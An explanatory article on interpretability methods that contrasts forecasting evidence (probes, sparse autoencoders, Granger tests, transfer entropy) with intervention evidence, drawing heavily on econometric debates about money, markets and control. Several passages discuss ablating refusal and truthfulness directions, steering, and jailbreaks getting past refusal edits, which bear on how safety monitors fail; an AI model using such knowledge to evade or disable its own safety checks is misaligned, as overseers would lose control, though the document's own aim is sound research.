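# Forecasting versus intervention in interpretability: how to tell whether a neural network uses an internal signal

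## What does it mean to say that a model uses a feature?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers the network computes between input and output. Its findings often take the form "the model uses this signal to do that", where the task might be counting the objects in a picture, recognising a dangerous request or judging whether a statement is true. Researchers support such claims with two main kinds of evidence. Some let the network run undisturbed and show that one quantity predicts another. Others change a quantity partway through a run and record what happens. Writers say "uses" in both cases, although the results can disagree.

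### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in the 2020 model GPT-3), and the network then converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

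Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of this process that the field has since taken over. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so it can remove something only by adding the negative of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole thing as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

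$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector the token started with, and the other two terms are what the two parts of layer $k$ add. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the verb has to come. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately.

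Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. It stays even if no later layer reads it. In a transformer, one signal can be "earlier" than another because it sits in a lower layer or because it sits at an earlier token, since attention heads in GPT-style models cannot attend to later tokens.

### Activations, features, probes and sparse autoencoders

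An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than to one as early researchers had hoped, so the field moved to a more flexible unit called a feature, which is a direction or subspace of activations treated as one signal. A direction is in effect a list of weights, and the sum of the activations multiplied by those weights is the strength of the feature at a given token.

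Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature simply as a subspace and leave it to further evidence whether the subspace means anything. The second definition is safer, because under the first, calling a direction a feature already asserts that it has effects, which is what needs testing.

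Researchers find features mainly with two tools. The first is a probe, a small model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property from activations. Training it requires labelled examples, such as prompts marked as harmful or harmless. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the property can be decoded from those activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the standard version does so by minimising

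$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ holds the strengths of the features, $D(z)$ is the rebuilt vector, and the second term penalises the SAE for switching on many features at once. Afterwards a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. Barez and colleagues list a good many faults in practice: between 10 and 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE hardly ever activate, and others duplicate each other. For present purposes a different limitation counts for more. The formula contains no term for what the network goes on to do with $h$, and neither does the training of a probe. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly class SAEs as a correlational method, popular because it can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for.

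### Four claims behind one verb

A researcher who has found a feature A, and perhaps another signal B, might mean any of the following by saying that the model uses A:

- (a) A forecasts B.
- (b) Changing A changes B.
- (c) The model's behaviour depends on A.
- (d) A carries the meaning that its label gives it.

One feature can forecast another without affecting it. Suppose a model either answers a request or refuses it, and researchers find a feature A in layer 10, which they label "harmful request", that forecasts a feature B in layer 20 well. The word "bomb" might switch on an earlier feature that feeds A and B separately. In that case, setting A to zero would leave B unchanged.

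Suppose instead that layer 20 does compute B from A, so removing A also removes B. If no later layer reads either of them, the model still refuses exactly as often as before.

Even if later layers read feature A and refusals stop when researchers remove it, the label "toxicity" can still be wrong. A may respond to mentions of a particular ethnic group, and the model may have learned to refuse requests that contain them. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility about refusals, and note that a model relying on toxicity itself would be much more likely to generalise safely than one relying on superficial correlates.

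The list does not include decodability, which differs from claim (a). A probe relates a signal to a label that people supplied, while claim (a) relates one signal to another inside the network. Both are findings about prediction and share its weaknesses. Most of the experiments on language models concern probes.

Experiments show that a model does not always use the information a probe can read from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a language model had picked the wrong value from about fifty candidates. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value on 73.9% of these trials, against 2% by chance. On those trials, the right value was in the residual stream but did not determine the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count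 objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with others did not change the predictions. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements falsely and broke the direction of a truthfulness probe down into SAE features. They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of answers, and removing a larger set of 54 flipped 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The probe-only features mostly affected the probe's reading,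 which shifted by a relative 0.24 when they were removed, compared with 0.05 for the shared set.

Claim (d) remains unsettled even for the features whose removal changed the model's answers. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this to mean that the removal took away evidence for "True". But removing a mere inclination to produce the word "True" would probably have much the same effect.

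### Pearl's ladder

The standard way to distinguish such claims comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which he also calls the ladder of causation.

The lowest rung is association, or seeing. For example, sales records are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. This is written as the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. The next rung is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Old records do not settle this, even if the price has doubled before, because the market conditions at the time may also have affected sales. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when someone sets $x$ rather than observing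 it. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin I took stopped my headache. Information from one rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one.

In a neural network, an experimenter can carry out do(h := value) literally by running the network, overwriting the activation h with the chosen value, and letting every later step proceed by its normal rules.

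One signal in a network can predict another without affecting it. Suppose a signal C is on for half of all inputs, and signals A and B each copy C correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. An experimenter who observes that A is on will find B on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, well above the base rate of 0.5. But A plays no part in computing B, so if the experimenter switches A on, the probability that B is on stays at the base rate, P(B = 1 | do(A := 1)) = 0.5. C is a confounder, a common cause of A and B that makes one predict the other.

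Observation can sometimes recover the right answer. If C is the only common cause and the researcher has recorded it, then

$$P(B \mid do(A)) = \sum_{c} P(B \mid A, C = c)\,P(C = c)$$

which comes to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The catch is in the "if". Pearl notes that in a three-variable case like this one the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption that nothing else links the two; the answer leans entirely on it. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a researcher would need a lot of confidence to vouch for the list of common causes. On the other hand, it is easy to overwrite A in a neural network and look, which nobody can do with a national economy.

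### What a probe for refusal shows, and what an edit shows

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models, using refusal as an example. Let $y = 1$ when the model refuses a prompt and $y = 0$ when it complies, and let $h$ be its internal representation at some layer.

A probe tests whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, that is, whether knowing $h$ helps to predict refusal. If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. Earlier layers may encode some other concept that drives both $h$ and the refusal, as C did in the calculation.

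In an intervention, the researcher replaces $h$ with a fixed value $\tilde h$ and compares the resulting refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, with the ordinary rate. If the rates differ, the researcher can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. A common cause of $h$ and refusal can't explain the difference, because the researcher set the value of $h$.

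Neither result shows that the only refusal mechanism has been found, since other pathways through the network may also produce refusals. Barez and colleagues likewise note that a well-known direction in the residual stream, which steers models towards or away from refusing, need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Nor does either result show that the direction means "refusal", since it may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take. An edit that works on the tested prompts may also fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals.

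The counterfactual question is what change to $h$ would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Joshi and colleagues hold that standard interventions do not answer this without a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. Pearl puts counterfactuals out of reach of experiment because nobody can give a patient a drug and then run the same patient again without it. With a network, we can do almost exactly that by keeping the weights and prompt the same and changing one activation. This seems to be enough to answer a question about raw activations, even without a structural model. But people usually want to know what the model would have done had it recognised the request as harmful, and answering that requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when editing activations answers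 a counterfactual as an open problem.

Interpretability papers often word their results as stronger causal claims than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, compare wording with method for 186 claims in 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatements. The widest gaps, found in 12.4% of claims, typically occurred when papers used verbs like "encodes" to report results from observational methods such as probing. These numbers are rough, because seven language models that sorted the same claims agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also measure only overstatement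 in the wording, and a paper can overstate a sound finding.

### Why it matters which claim is true

How much evidence we need about a feature depends on what we want to use it for. An engineer who deletes a feature to stop a behaviour needs the behaviour to depend on that feature. If the feature only predicted the behaviour, the behaviour will continue and the engineer will have lost a way to predict it. Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push behaviour one way, also requires this dependence. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. A safety argument that a model will not do something because we have removed the feature behind it requires more evidence, since it must also rule out other routes to the same behaviour. A feature used as a warning signal only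 has to predict the behaviour, but it must keep doing so in the conditions where people rely on it.

Some interpretability methods establish that one signal inside a network, A, forecasts another, B, meaning that A's past improves the forecast of B beyond what B's own past and the chosen controls give. The economist Clive Granger called this relationship causality, a word that can lead readers to conclude that A acts on B, and therefore that the model uses A. Can a forecasting result justify any claim about mechanism, or does such a claim always require changing A and observing what follows?

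## What does a Granger test measure?

Economists often want to know which of two quantities drives the other when they have only a record of both. Advertising budgets, for example, rise and fall with consumer spending. The adverts may be selling goods, or firms may be setting their budgets as a share of sales. Granger proposed using forecasts to settle such questions. He took the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who suggested in 1956 that one signal is causal to a second if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second.

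### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began with all the information in the universe up to the moment before $t$. Call it $U$, and let $\sigma^2(Y \mid U)$ be the variance of the errors in the best possible forecast of $Y_t$ from that information. Then $X$ causes $Y$ if

$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X)$$

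where $U - X$ is the same information without the history of $X$. So $X$ is a cause of $Y$ only if its past helps to forecast $Y$ in a way that nothing else in the universe can make up for.

In 1980 Granger restated the definition in an essay later reprinted as *Testing for Causality* (2001). With $\Omega_t$ for all the knowledge available at time $t$, $X$ causes $Y$ if, for some set of values $S$,

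$$P(Y_{t+1} \in S \mid \Omega_t) \neq P(Y_{t+1} \in S \mid \Omega_t - X)$$

This version is broader, because it includes cases where $X$ makes $Y$ more or less variable without moving its average. It rests on three axioms, which Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, sets out:

- The past and present may cause the future, but the future cannot cause the past.
- The information contains no redundant variable, meaning one that is an exact function of others.
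- Causal relationships keep the same direction over time.

The definition rules out redundancy because if the universe contained an exact copy of $X$, removing $X$ would not make the forecast worse, so $X$ could never count as a cause of anything. This is a problem for neural networks, where the same information often sits in several places.

Granger defended the axiom of constant direction with the example of ice-cream sales, which may track the number of patients leaving a city's hospital for a while but will not do so over a long enough period. The axiom sometimes fails in economics. Hendry (2017) points out in *Granger Causality* that movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries under the gold standard, whereas interest rates can affect the flow of money under floating exchange rates.

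The definition also requires some randomness. If we can predict $Y$ exactly from its own past, no other series can improve the forecast, so Granger accepted that $Y$ then has no causes but its own past. A neural network computes the same activations every time it gets the same input, so a researcher who applies the test to activations has to vary the inputs to get randomness.

### From the universe to a list of variables

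Granger's definition uses all the information in the universe, $U$, which nobody can collect. He called this part "completely unreal" and replaced $U$ with a chosen set of series, $D$. He also restricted himself to linear forecasts, judged by the variance of their errors. He wrote that "causality" would from then on mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". Later users have tended to leave out "in mean with respect to a specified set D".

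The set matters because leaving out a confounder can create what Granger called spurious causality. In one of his examples (with the letters changed), a series $W$ drives $Y$ one step later, while $X$ and $Z$ are two noisy readings of $W$:

$$Y_t = W_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad X_t = W_t + \text{noise}, \qquad Z_t = W_t + \text{noise}$$

If the set contains only $X$ and $Y$, then $X$ causes $Y$ by the definition, although it plays no part in producing $Y$. The same is true of $Z$ if the set contains only $Z$ and $Y$. Once $W$ is added, neither $X$ nor $Z$ counts as a cause. Granger also wrote that neither would count if the set contained $X$ and $Z$ but not $W$. That is true of exact copies, but it seems to be a mistake here. Two readings with independent noise give a better estimate of $W$ than one, so each would improve the forecast and both would count as causes.

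### The linear test, step by step

Suppose we have 100 usable observations of $Y$ and want to know whether $X$ Granger-causes it, with two lags (past values) of each series. We first fit a regression of $Y$ on its own lags:

$$Y_t = a_0 + a_1 Y_{t-1} + a_2 Y_{t-2} + e_t$$

We then fit a second regression that adds the lags of $X$:

$$Y_t = a'_0 + a'_1 Y_{t-1} + a'_2 Y_{t-2} + b_1 X_{t-1} + b_2 X_{t-2} + e'_t$$

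For each regression we square the errors and add them up, which gives the residual sum of squares (RSS). Say it is 50 without $X$ and 40 with it. The RSS can never rise when we add variables, even useless ones, because the fitting procedure is free to give them coefficients of zero. So we need to know whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure is the F statistic, which compares the fall per added coefficient with the error that remains:

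$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{without}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{with}})/g}{\text{RSS}_{\text{with}}/(T-k)} = \frac{(50-40)/2}{40/95} \approx 11.9$$

Here $g = 2$ is the number of added coefficients, $T = 100$ is the number of observations, and $k = 5$ is the number of coefficients in the larger regression, including the intercept. If the true coefficients on $X$ were both zero, $F$ would exceed about 3.1 only 5% of the time, and it would reach 11.9 about once in 40,000 samples. We therefore reject the hypothesis that $X$ does not Granger-cause $Y$. To test whether $Y$ Granger-causes $X$, we swap the two series and repeat the test. Both tests can be significant, which Granger called feedback.

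The F statistic depends on the amount of data as well as on the strength of the relationship. With 10,000 observations instead of 100, a fall in the RSS of only 0.06% would be significant at the 5% level. Economists rarely have that much data, but anyone studying a neural network can easily generate it, so in interpretability significance alone is a poor measure of how much $X$ helps.

In 1972, the economist Christopher Sims published a different test, which regresses $X$ on past, present and future values of $Y$. If the future values have non-zero coefficients, $X$ helps to forecast $Y$. The two tests are equivalent for linear forecasts. However, *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) found that Granger's condition is stricter than Sims's when we define non-causality by conditional independence instead.

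### Transfer entropy

A common measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, which in the example is $\ln(50/40) \approx 0.223$. It is zero when $X$ adds nothing and grows as the forecast improves. In a finite sample, the estimate is slightly positive even for unrelated series, averaging about 0.02 with 100 observations and two added lags.

Transfer entropy expresses the same idea without assuming a linear model. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it because the measure then in use, mutual information, has no direction and does not separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. Write $H$ for entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and $Y^-$ and $X^-$ for the past of each series. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is

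$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y^-) - H(Y_t \mid Y^-, X^-)$$

or how much the past of $X$ reduces our uncertainty about the next value of $Y$ once we know the past of $Y$.

For variables that jointly follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the Granger log ratio is exactly twice the transfer entropy, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. This is because the entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the constant cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other. In the example, the transfer entropy is about 0.112 nats, or 0.16 bits.

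When the variables are not Gaussian, transfer entropy and a linear Granger test can disagree completely. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each either on or off, $X$ is set by an independent fair coin flip at every step, and $Y$ is on exactly when $X$ and $Y$ differed at the step before. The past of $Y$ alone predicts its next value no better than chance, but the two pasts together determine it. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is therefore one bit, the maximum for an on/off variable. A linear regression would show no effect, because neither $X_{t-1}$ nor $Y_{t-1}$ on its own correlates with $Y_t$.

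*Information Flows?* (2015) argues against describing that bit as information that flowed from $X$ to $Y$, because transfer entropy can assign to one source an influence that has no single location. In the coin example, the past of $X$ helps predict $Y$ only when combined with the past of $Y$. Like a Granger test, transfer entropy can also mislead when a relevant variable is missing. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) found that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without suitable controls produces many links that do not exist. It is also harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues note that results vary with the estimation technique, and that they knew of no general formula for testing significance.

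### Choices that can change the answer

A researcher has to choose how many lags to include. If $Y$ depends on its own value four steps back and the regression includes only two lags, $X$ may improve the forecast only because it carries information about the omitted lags of $Y$. Ideally we would condition on the whole past of $Y$, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends for transfer entropy, but each extra lag leaves less data for estimating the regression. Maziarz reports that investigators who asked whether money causes income reached different conclusions with the same test because they chose different lag lengths.

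The choice of controls is harder, because leaving out a common cause can create a false link while putting in a variable that correlates with $X$ can hide a real one. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out how much it hides. They considered a linear system in which $X$ affects $Y$ one step later and compared two quantities. $F^{op}$ is the response of $Y$ to a typical fluctuation in $X$, relative to the noise in $Y$. $F^{GC}$ is the proportional rise in the forecast's error variance when we leave $X$ out. With $\rho$ for the correlation between $X$ and $Y$,

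$$F^{GC} = F^{op}(1 - \rho^2)$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the Granger measure is 64% smaller than the response, because the past of $Y$ already contains most of the information in $X$. Adding more controls can only widen the gap in such a system. In brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions, the Granger measure was 39.4% below the response when the only control was the receiving region's own activity, and 73.0% below it when the controls included all the other regions. Cattafesta and colleagues calculated the response from a fitted linear model rather than by stimulating the brain, so these figures show how much controls shrink the measure, but not how well either quantity matches the real effects.

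*Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series* (Dufour and Renault, 1998) shows that, with control variables, the result can also depend on how far ahead the test forecasts. Suppose $X$ affects $Z$ one step later and $Z$ affects $Y$ one step after that. If $Z$ is among the controls, $X$ adds nothing to a forecast of $Y$ one step ahead but improves a forecast two steps ahead. The standard test forecasts only one step ahead, so it would miss this influence.

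The standard test also assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their average, variance and correlations over time stay the same. Two series that drift can seem to predict each other by chance, and Maziarz cites simulations in which the test too often found causality between independent drifting series. The usual remedy is to analyse the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels, but this can alter the result. One study of South Korea found no significant relation between GDP and power consumption with one model, but strong causality in both directions with another that allowed for a long-run link between the two. Taking logarithms can also change the result. In data on income, earnings and the money supply, a causal relation in the raw numbers disappeared in the logs.

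The sampling interval can change the apparent direction of influence. Granger noted that a one-way influence that is clear in monthly data may look simultaneous, or like feedback, in quarterly data. Measurement error can have a similar effect, which Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) call noise-induced Granger causality. If $Y$ drives $X$ and our record of $Y$ is noisy, the past of $X$ may contain information about the true $Y$ that the record lacks, and so help to forecast $Y$ even though $X$ does not affect it.

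### Forecasting data the model has not seen

The F-test above compares the regressions on the same 100 observations used to fit them. Researchers usually also try several lag lengths and sets of variables on those observations and keep whichever fit best, which makes a chance relationship more likely to pass the test. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* that because the definition concerns forecasting, the test should compare forecasts of data not used to build the models.

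Ashley and colleagues fitted their models to 60 quarters of US data, from 1956 to 1970, and forecast the next 20. Adding past advertising to a model of consumer spending cut the error variance by 13% in the fitting period (from 245 to 213, in millionths). On the held-out quarters, it raised the mean squared error by 11% (from 261 to 290). Another version of the model improved the held-out forecasts by 5%, which was not significant. Adding past consumer spending to a model of advertising cut the held-out error by 26%. They concluded that they had no good evidence that advertising drives consumption, and some evidence for the reverse.

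In-sample tests still remained common, partly because held-out tests need so much data. Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, report that establishing a 20% reduction in squared error at the 5% level typically takes 80 to 100 held-out observations. The fall from 50 to 40 in the worked example is a 20% reduction, so confirming it would require nearly as many new observations as the original sample contained. As a compromise, they propose splitting the data at every feasible point and, for each split, fitting the models on each part to forecast the other. Interpretability researchers have less need for this compromise because they can run the network on more text. But if the new text comes from the same source as the old, good forecasts on it rule out overfitting without showing that the relationship would hold on other kinds of input.

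### What a significant result states

In the worked example, a significant result means that a fall in error this large would be very unlikely in a sample of 100 if two lags of $X$ added nothing to a linear forecast of $Y$ from two lags of $Y$. This interpretation applies only to the controls, lags, transformations, sampling interval and period that the researcher chose, and it relies on the regression's assumptions about the errors. Leamer (1985) accepted such regressions for forecasting and description but questioned causal readings of them, and preferred to call the relationship "precedence".

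A non-significant result is even weaker evidence. $X$ may have no influence on $Y$, or its influence may be non-linear, take more than one step, be already accounted for by the controls, or be too small to detect in the available data.

Suppose $X$ is the strength of feature A inside a network and $Y$ is the strength of feature B. A significant result then supports the claim that A forecasts B, given the other signals on the list.

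## Why did econometricians conclude that precedence is not causation?

Feature A can forecast feature B even if claim (b), that changing A would change B, is false. Economists argued in the 1970s and 1980s over whether forecasts justify such claims, because governments wanted to know what would happen if they changed the money supply or fixed a price.

Christopher Sims, who published a version of Granger's test in 1972, later proposed studying such questions with vector autoregressions, sets of equations that forecast each variable from the recent past of all of them. The established approach, which came from an economics research institute called the Cowles Commission, required economists to decide from theory which variables could affect which. Sims called many of these decisions "incredible".

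Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, had some sympathy with this criticism. But when he asked whether anyone could draw causal conclusions from a vector autoregression without a theory, he answered "quite clearly no". He allowed one exception. If someone has already tried the change in question, we can use the results to plan further changes of the same kind.

The economist Thomas Sargent wrote in 1977 that Granger's definition does not in general match the one economists use. *Causality and probability*, a survey of the subject, quotes his version of the usual definition, in which a relation is causal if it stays the same when someone changes the process that governs the cause.

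### Weather forecasts and the choice of controls

Weather forecasts regularly precede the weather. Past rain and forecasts together predict tomorrow's rain better than past rain alone, so in a test with only those two series, forecasts Granger-cause rain. As Leamer remarks, few of us take this as evidence that forecasts cause the weather.

Granger's definition allows a reply to this objection. If the controls include everything the forecasters know, such as air pressure, their forecast adds nothing to the prediction and no longer counts as a cause.

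Leamer answered that somebody still has to choose the controls. We would include air pressure and leave out the money supply, because we already believe that forecasters passively collect information about the weather and that money is not part of it. Those causal beliefs don't come from the data on forecasts and rain. Economists have the same problem with money and income. Money might only predict income, as a forecast predicts rain, or it might help cause it, as low pressure to the west helps cause rain. Leamer held that nobody could settle this by studying the money and income series alone. The same question applies to a feature in a neural network, since later layers may act on it or it may only summarize information they get elsewhere.

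Knowing what to control for may not be enough either. In another of Leamer's examples, a statistician finds that the more firefighters a city sends to a fire, the worse the damage, and recommends closing the fire department. The obvious control is the damage the fire could have done, but nobody observes that directly. The estimated effect of a firefighter may change greatly depending on which proxy the statistician uses. Leamer imagines the city hiring one econometrician after another, each rejecting the previous one's assumption about which variable is unrelated to how bad the fires are. The story mocks the Cowles approach, which he thought required more certainty about such assumptions than anyone has.

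### Money and income

In 1963 Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz pointed out that changes in the growth of the money supply tended to come before changes in income. They and other monetarists concluded that erratic monetary policy was the main cause of booms and recessions. James Tobin replied in 1970 with a model that produces the same timing even though monetary policy does not cause the fluctuations. The money supply could be responding passively to other variables.

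Sims tested the monetarists' view in 1972. If income fed back into money, future values of money would help explain present income, but he found that they did not. Sims recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (2011), that this confirmed the monetarists' statistical specification. The Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics, quotes him acknowledging that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the inference from "after this" to "because of this" that logic textbooks list as a fallacy.

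The 1972 test used only money and income. In 1980 Sims ran a vector autoregression that also included prices and interest rates, with twelve past values of each variable. Leamer reports that Sims then found "the opposite". *Causality and probability* reports more cautiously that the earlier result no longer held and that money accounted for only 4% of the variance in national output. Such percentages are unreliable because the errors in the different equations are correlated, and the researcher has to decide how to divide the shared part among the variables. Leamer objected that the data don't determine this choice.

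The reversal does not by itself show that the first finding was wrong. If interest rates drive both money and income, then adding interest rates to the regression removes a false link. But if a larger money supply lowers interest rates, and lower rates raise spending, adding them hides a real effect. Money would stop improving the forecast in both cases, so we would need a theory of how interest rates work to know which case we are in.

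Economists who studied the question kept choosing different controls. Leamer lists four published choices:

- no other variables;
- unemployment, wages, domestic prices and import prices;
- interest rates, domestic prices, and federal spending and revenue;
- prices and credit.

In his Nobel lecture, Sims called the monetarists' views "essentially incorrect", although their regression had passed his test. He thought that with better statistical tools, their Keynesian opponents might have built a model that reproduced both the timing and the test result without making money the main source of fluctuations.

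### Leamer's definition of a cause

Leamer defined X as a cause of Y if a specified modification of X's path alters the distribution of Y. He preferred "modification" to "intervention" because the change can happen without anyone causing it. For example, an economist can ask how extra grain would affect prices, whether it comes from government stores or from good weather.

The word "specified" matters because there may be several ways to change X, with different results. Suppose doctors openly give a drug to one group of patients and the traditional treatment to another. The first group may recover faster because they expect the drug to work. If the second group gets a dummy pill instead, and nobody knows who got which, expectations are the same in both groups and the difference may vanish. So prescribing the drug can improve health even if the chemical does nothing, and whether "the drug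 causes recovery" depends on which change we mean.

A variable that depends on the rest of the system poses another problem, because it may never have moved independently in the recorded data. For such a variable X, Leamer uses a surrogate, an outside variable that moves X and can affect Y only through X. Economists usually call this an instrument. In the weather example, the modification might be to force the weatherman at gunpoint to predict sunshine. We have no data on that, but we may have data on his health, which could also alter his forecasts. If the weather does not vary with his health, threatening him would not change the weather either. Seeding the clouds would also change the forecast, but it is not a proper surrogate because it affects the weather directly.

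This test also relies on theory, since we have to assume that a weatherman's health can affect the weather only through the forecast. With a neural network, an experimenter can set A directly and doesn't need a surrogate. The warning about cloud seeding still applies, because the edit must not change anything else that affects B.

### A market with only two variables

In the examples so far, the trouble came from a third variable. Leamer next constructed a model without one, to show that precedence and causation differ even then. Let $p$ be the price of a product and $q$ the quantity sold, with $p'$ and $q'$ for their values one period earlier. With simpler letters than his, the model is

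$$\text{Demand:}\quad p = a\,q + b\,p' + c\,q' + u$$

$$\text{Supply:}\quad q = d\,p + e\,p' + f\,q' + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are random shocks. The modification is a government takeover of the producers, after which the government fixes the quantity. The supply equation then no longer applies, but buyers behave as before, so the demand equation still does. Quantity therefore causes price if either $a$ or $c$ differs from zero.

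A Granger test estimates neither of these numbers. It forecasts $p$ from $p'$ and $q'$ alone, and if we substitute the supply equation into the demand equation, the coefficient on $q'$ comes out as

$$\frac{c + a f}{1 - a d}$$

If this is not zero, then $a$ and $c$ cannot both be zero. So in this model, if quantity precedes price, it also causes price.

One variable can also affect another without preceding it. In a market for fresh fish where each day's catch depends on luck and sells out the same day, a large catch lowers that day's price, so $a$ is negative. Yesterday's catch does not affect today's catch or today's price, so $c$ and $f$ are zero. The coefficient is then also zero and quantity does not precede price, even though a government that restricted catches would raise the price of fish.

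The coefficient can also be zero because two effects cancel. Let $a = -1$, $c = 0.5$, $d = 0$ and $f = 0.5$. One extra unit sold last period directly raises today's price by 0.5, perhaps because buyers acquired a taste for the product. It also raises today's supply by 0.5, which lowers today's price by 0.5. The past quantity is then useless for forecasting the price, but if a government fixed the quantity, each extra unit would lower the price by 1. With $a = -100$ and $c = 50$, the coefficient would still be zero, so a coefficient near zero does not show that the effect is small.

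Sims had also suggested using the test to check whether a regression of one variable on another is safe to interpret. In this market, a planner could work out the effect of fixing the quantity from an ordinary regression of $p$ on $q$, $q'$ and $p'$, provided that quantity is exogenous. Leamer calls quantity exogenous if the relationship in the regression would stay the same after the takeover. It would stay the same if today's price does not affect today's quantity ($d = 0$) and the shocks to supply and demand are unrelated.

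The test does not check either condition. Wheat farmers might use last year's price to decide how much to sow, so $e$ is not zero and price precedes quantity. But quantity can still be exogenous, because this year's harvest does not depend on this year's price. If sellers respond to prices within the day and nothing carries over to the next day, price does not precede quantity, but quantity is not exogenous.

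Even the one favourable result, that quantity causes price if quantity precedes price, assumes a perfectly specified model. Leamer points out that small faults, such as measurement errors, bias all the coefficients a little. With enough data, the test will then find precedence even if there is no causation.

### How a successful policy hides its effect

The kind of cancellation in the market example can happen by design rather than by unlikely coincidence. Leamer cites a control problem of Sargent's in which it happens because someone chooses one variable to keep another as steady as possible.

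Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, gives the example of a ship in heavy seas. The helmsman moves the rudder to cancel the push of the waves, and the ship stays on course. The rudder constantly affects the ship's direction, but its position does not predict that direction.

We can put made-up numbers on this. Let $y_t$ be the ship's deviation from its course, $x_t$ the position of the rudder and $u_t$ the push of the latest wave:

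$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + x_t + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t$$

Nine-tenths of any deviation carries over to the next moment. The rudder acts on the ship at once and then again one step later, half as strongly. A helmsman who wants to hold the course will set

$$x_t = -0.9\,y_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-1}$$

When we substitute this into the first equation, everything cancels except the wave, so $y_t = u_t$. Past rudder positions don't help forecast the deviation, but past deviations do help forecast the rudder position. Someone who treated the Granger tests as tests of causation would conclude that the ship moves the rudder and the rudder has no effect on the ship. But locking the rudder in the middle would raise the variance of the ship's deviation to about 5.3 times its previous value.

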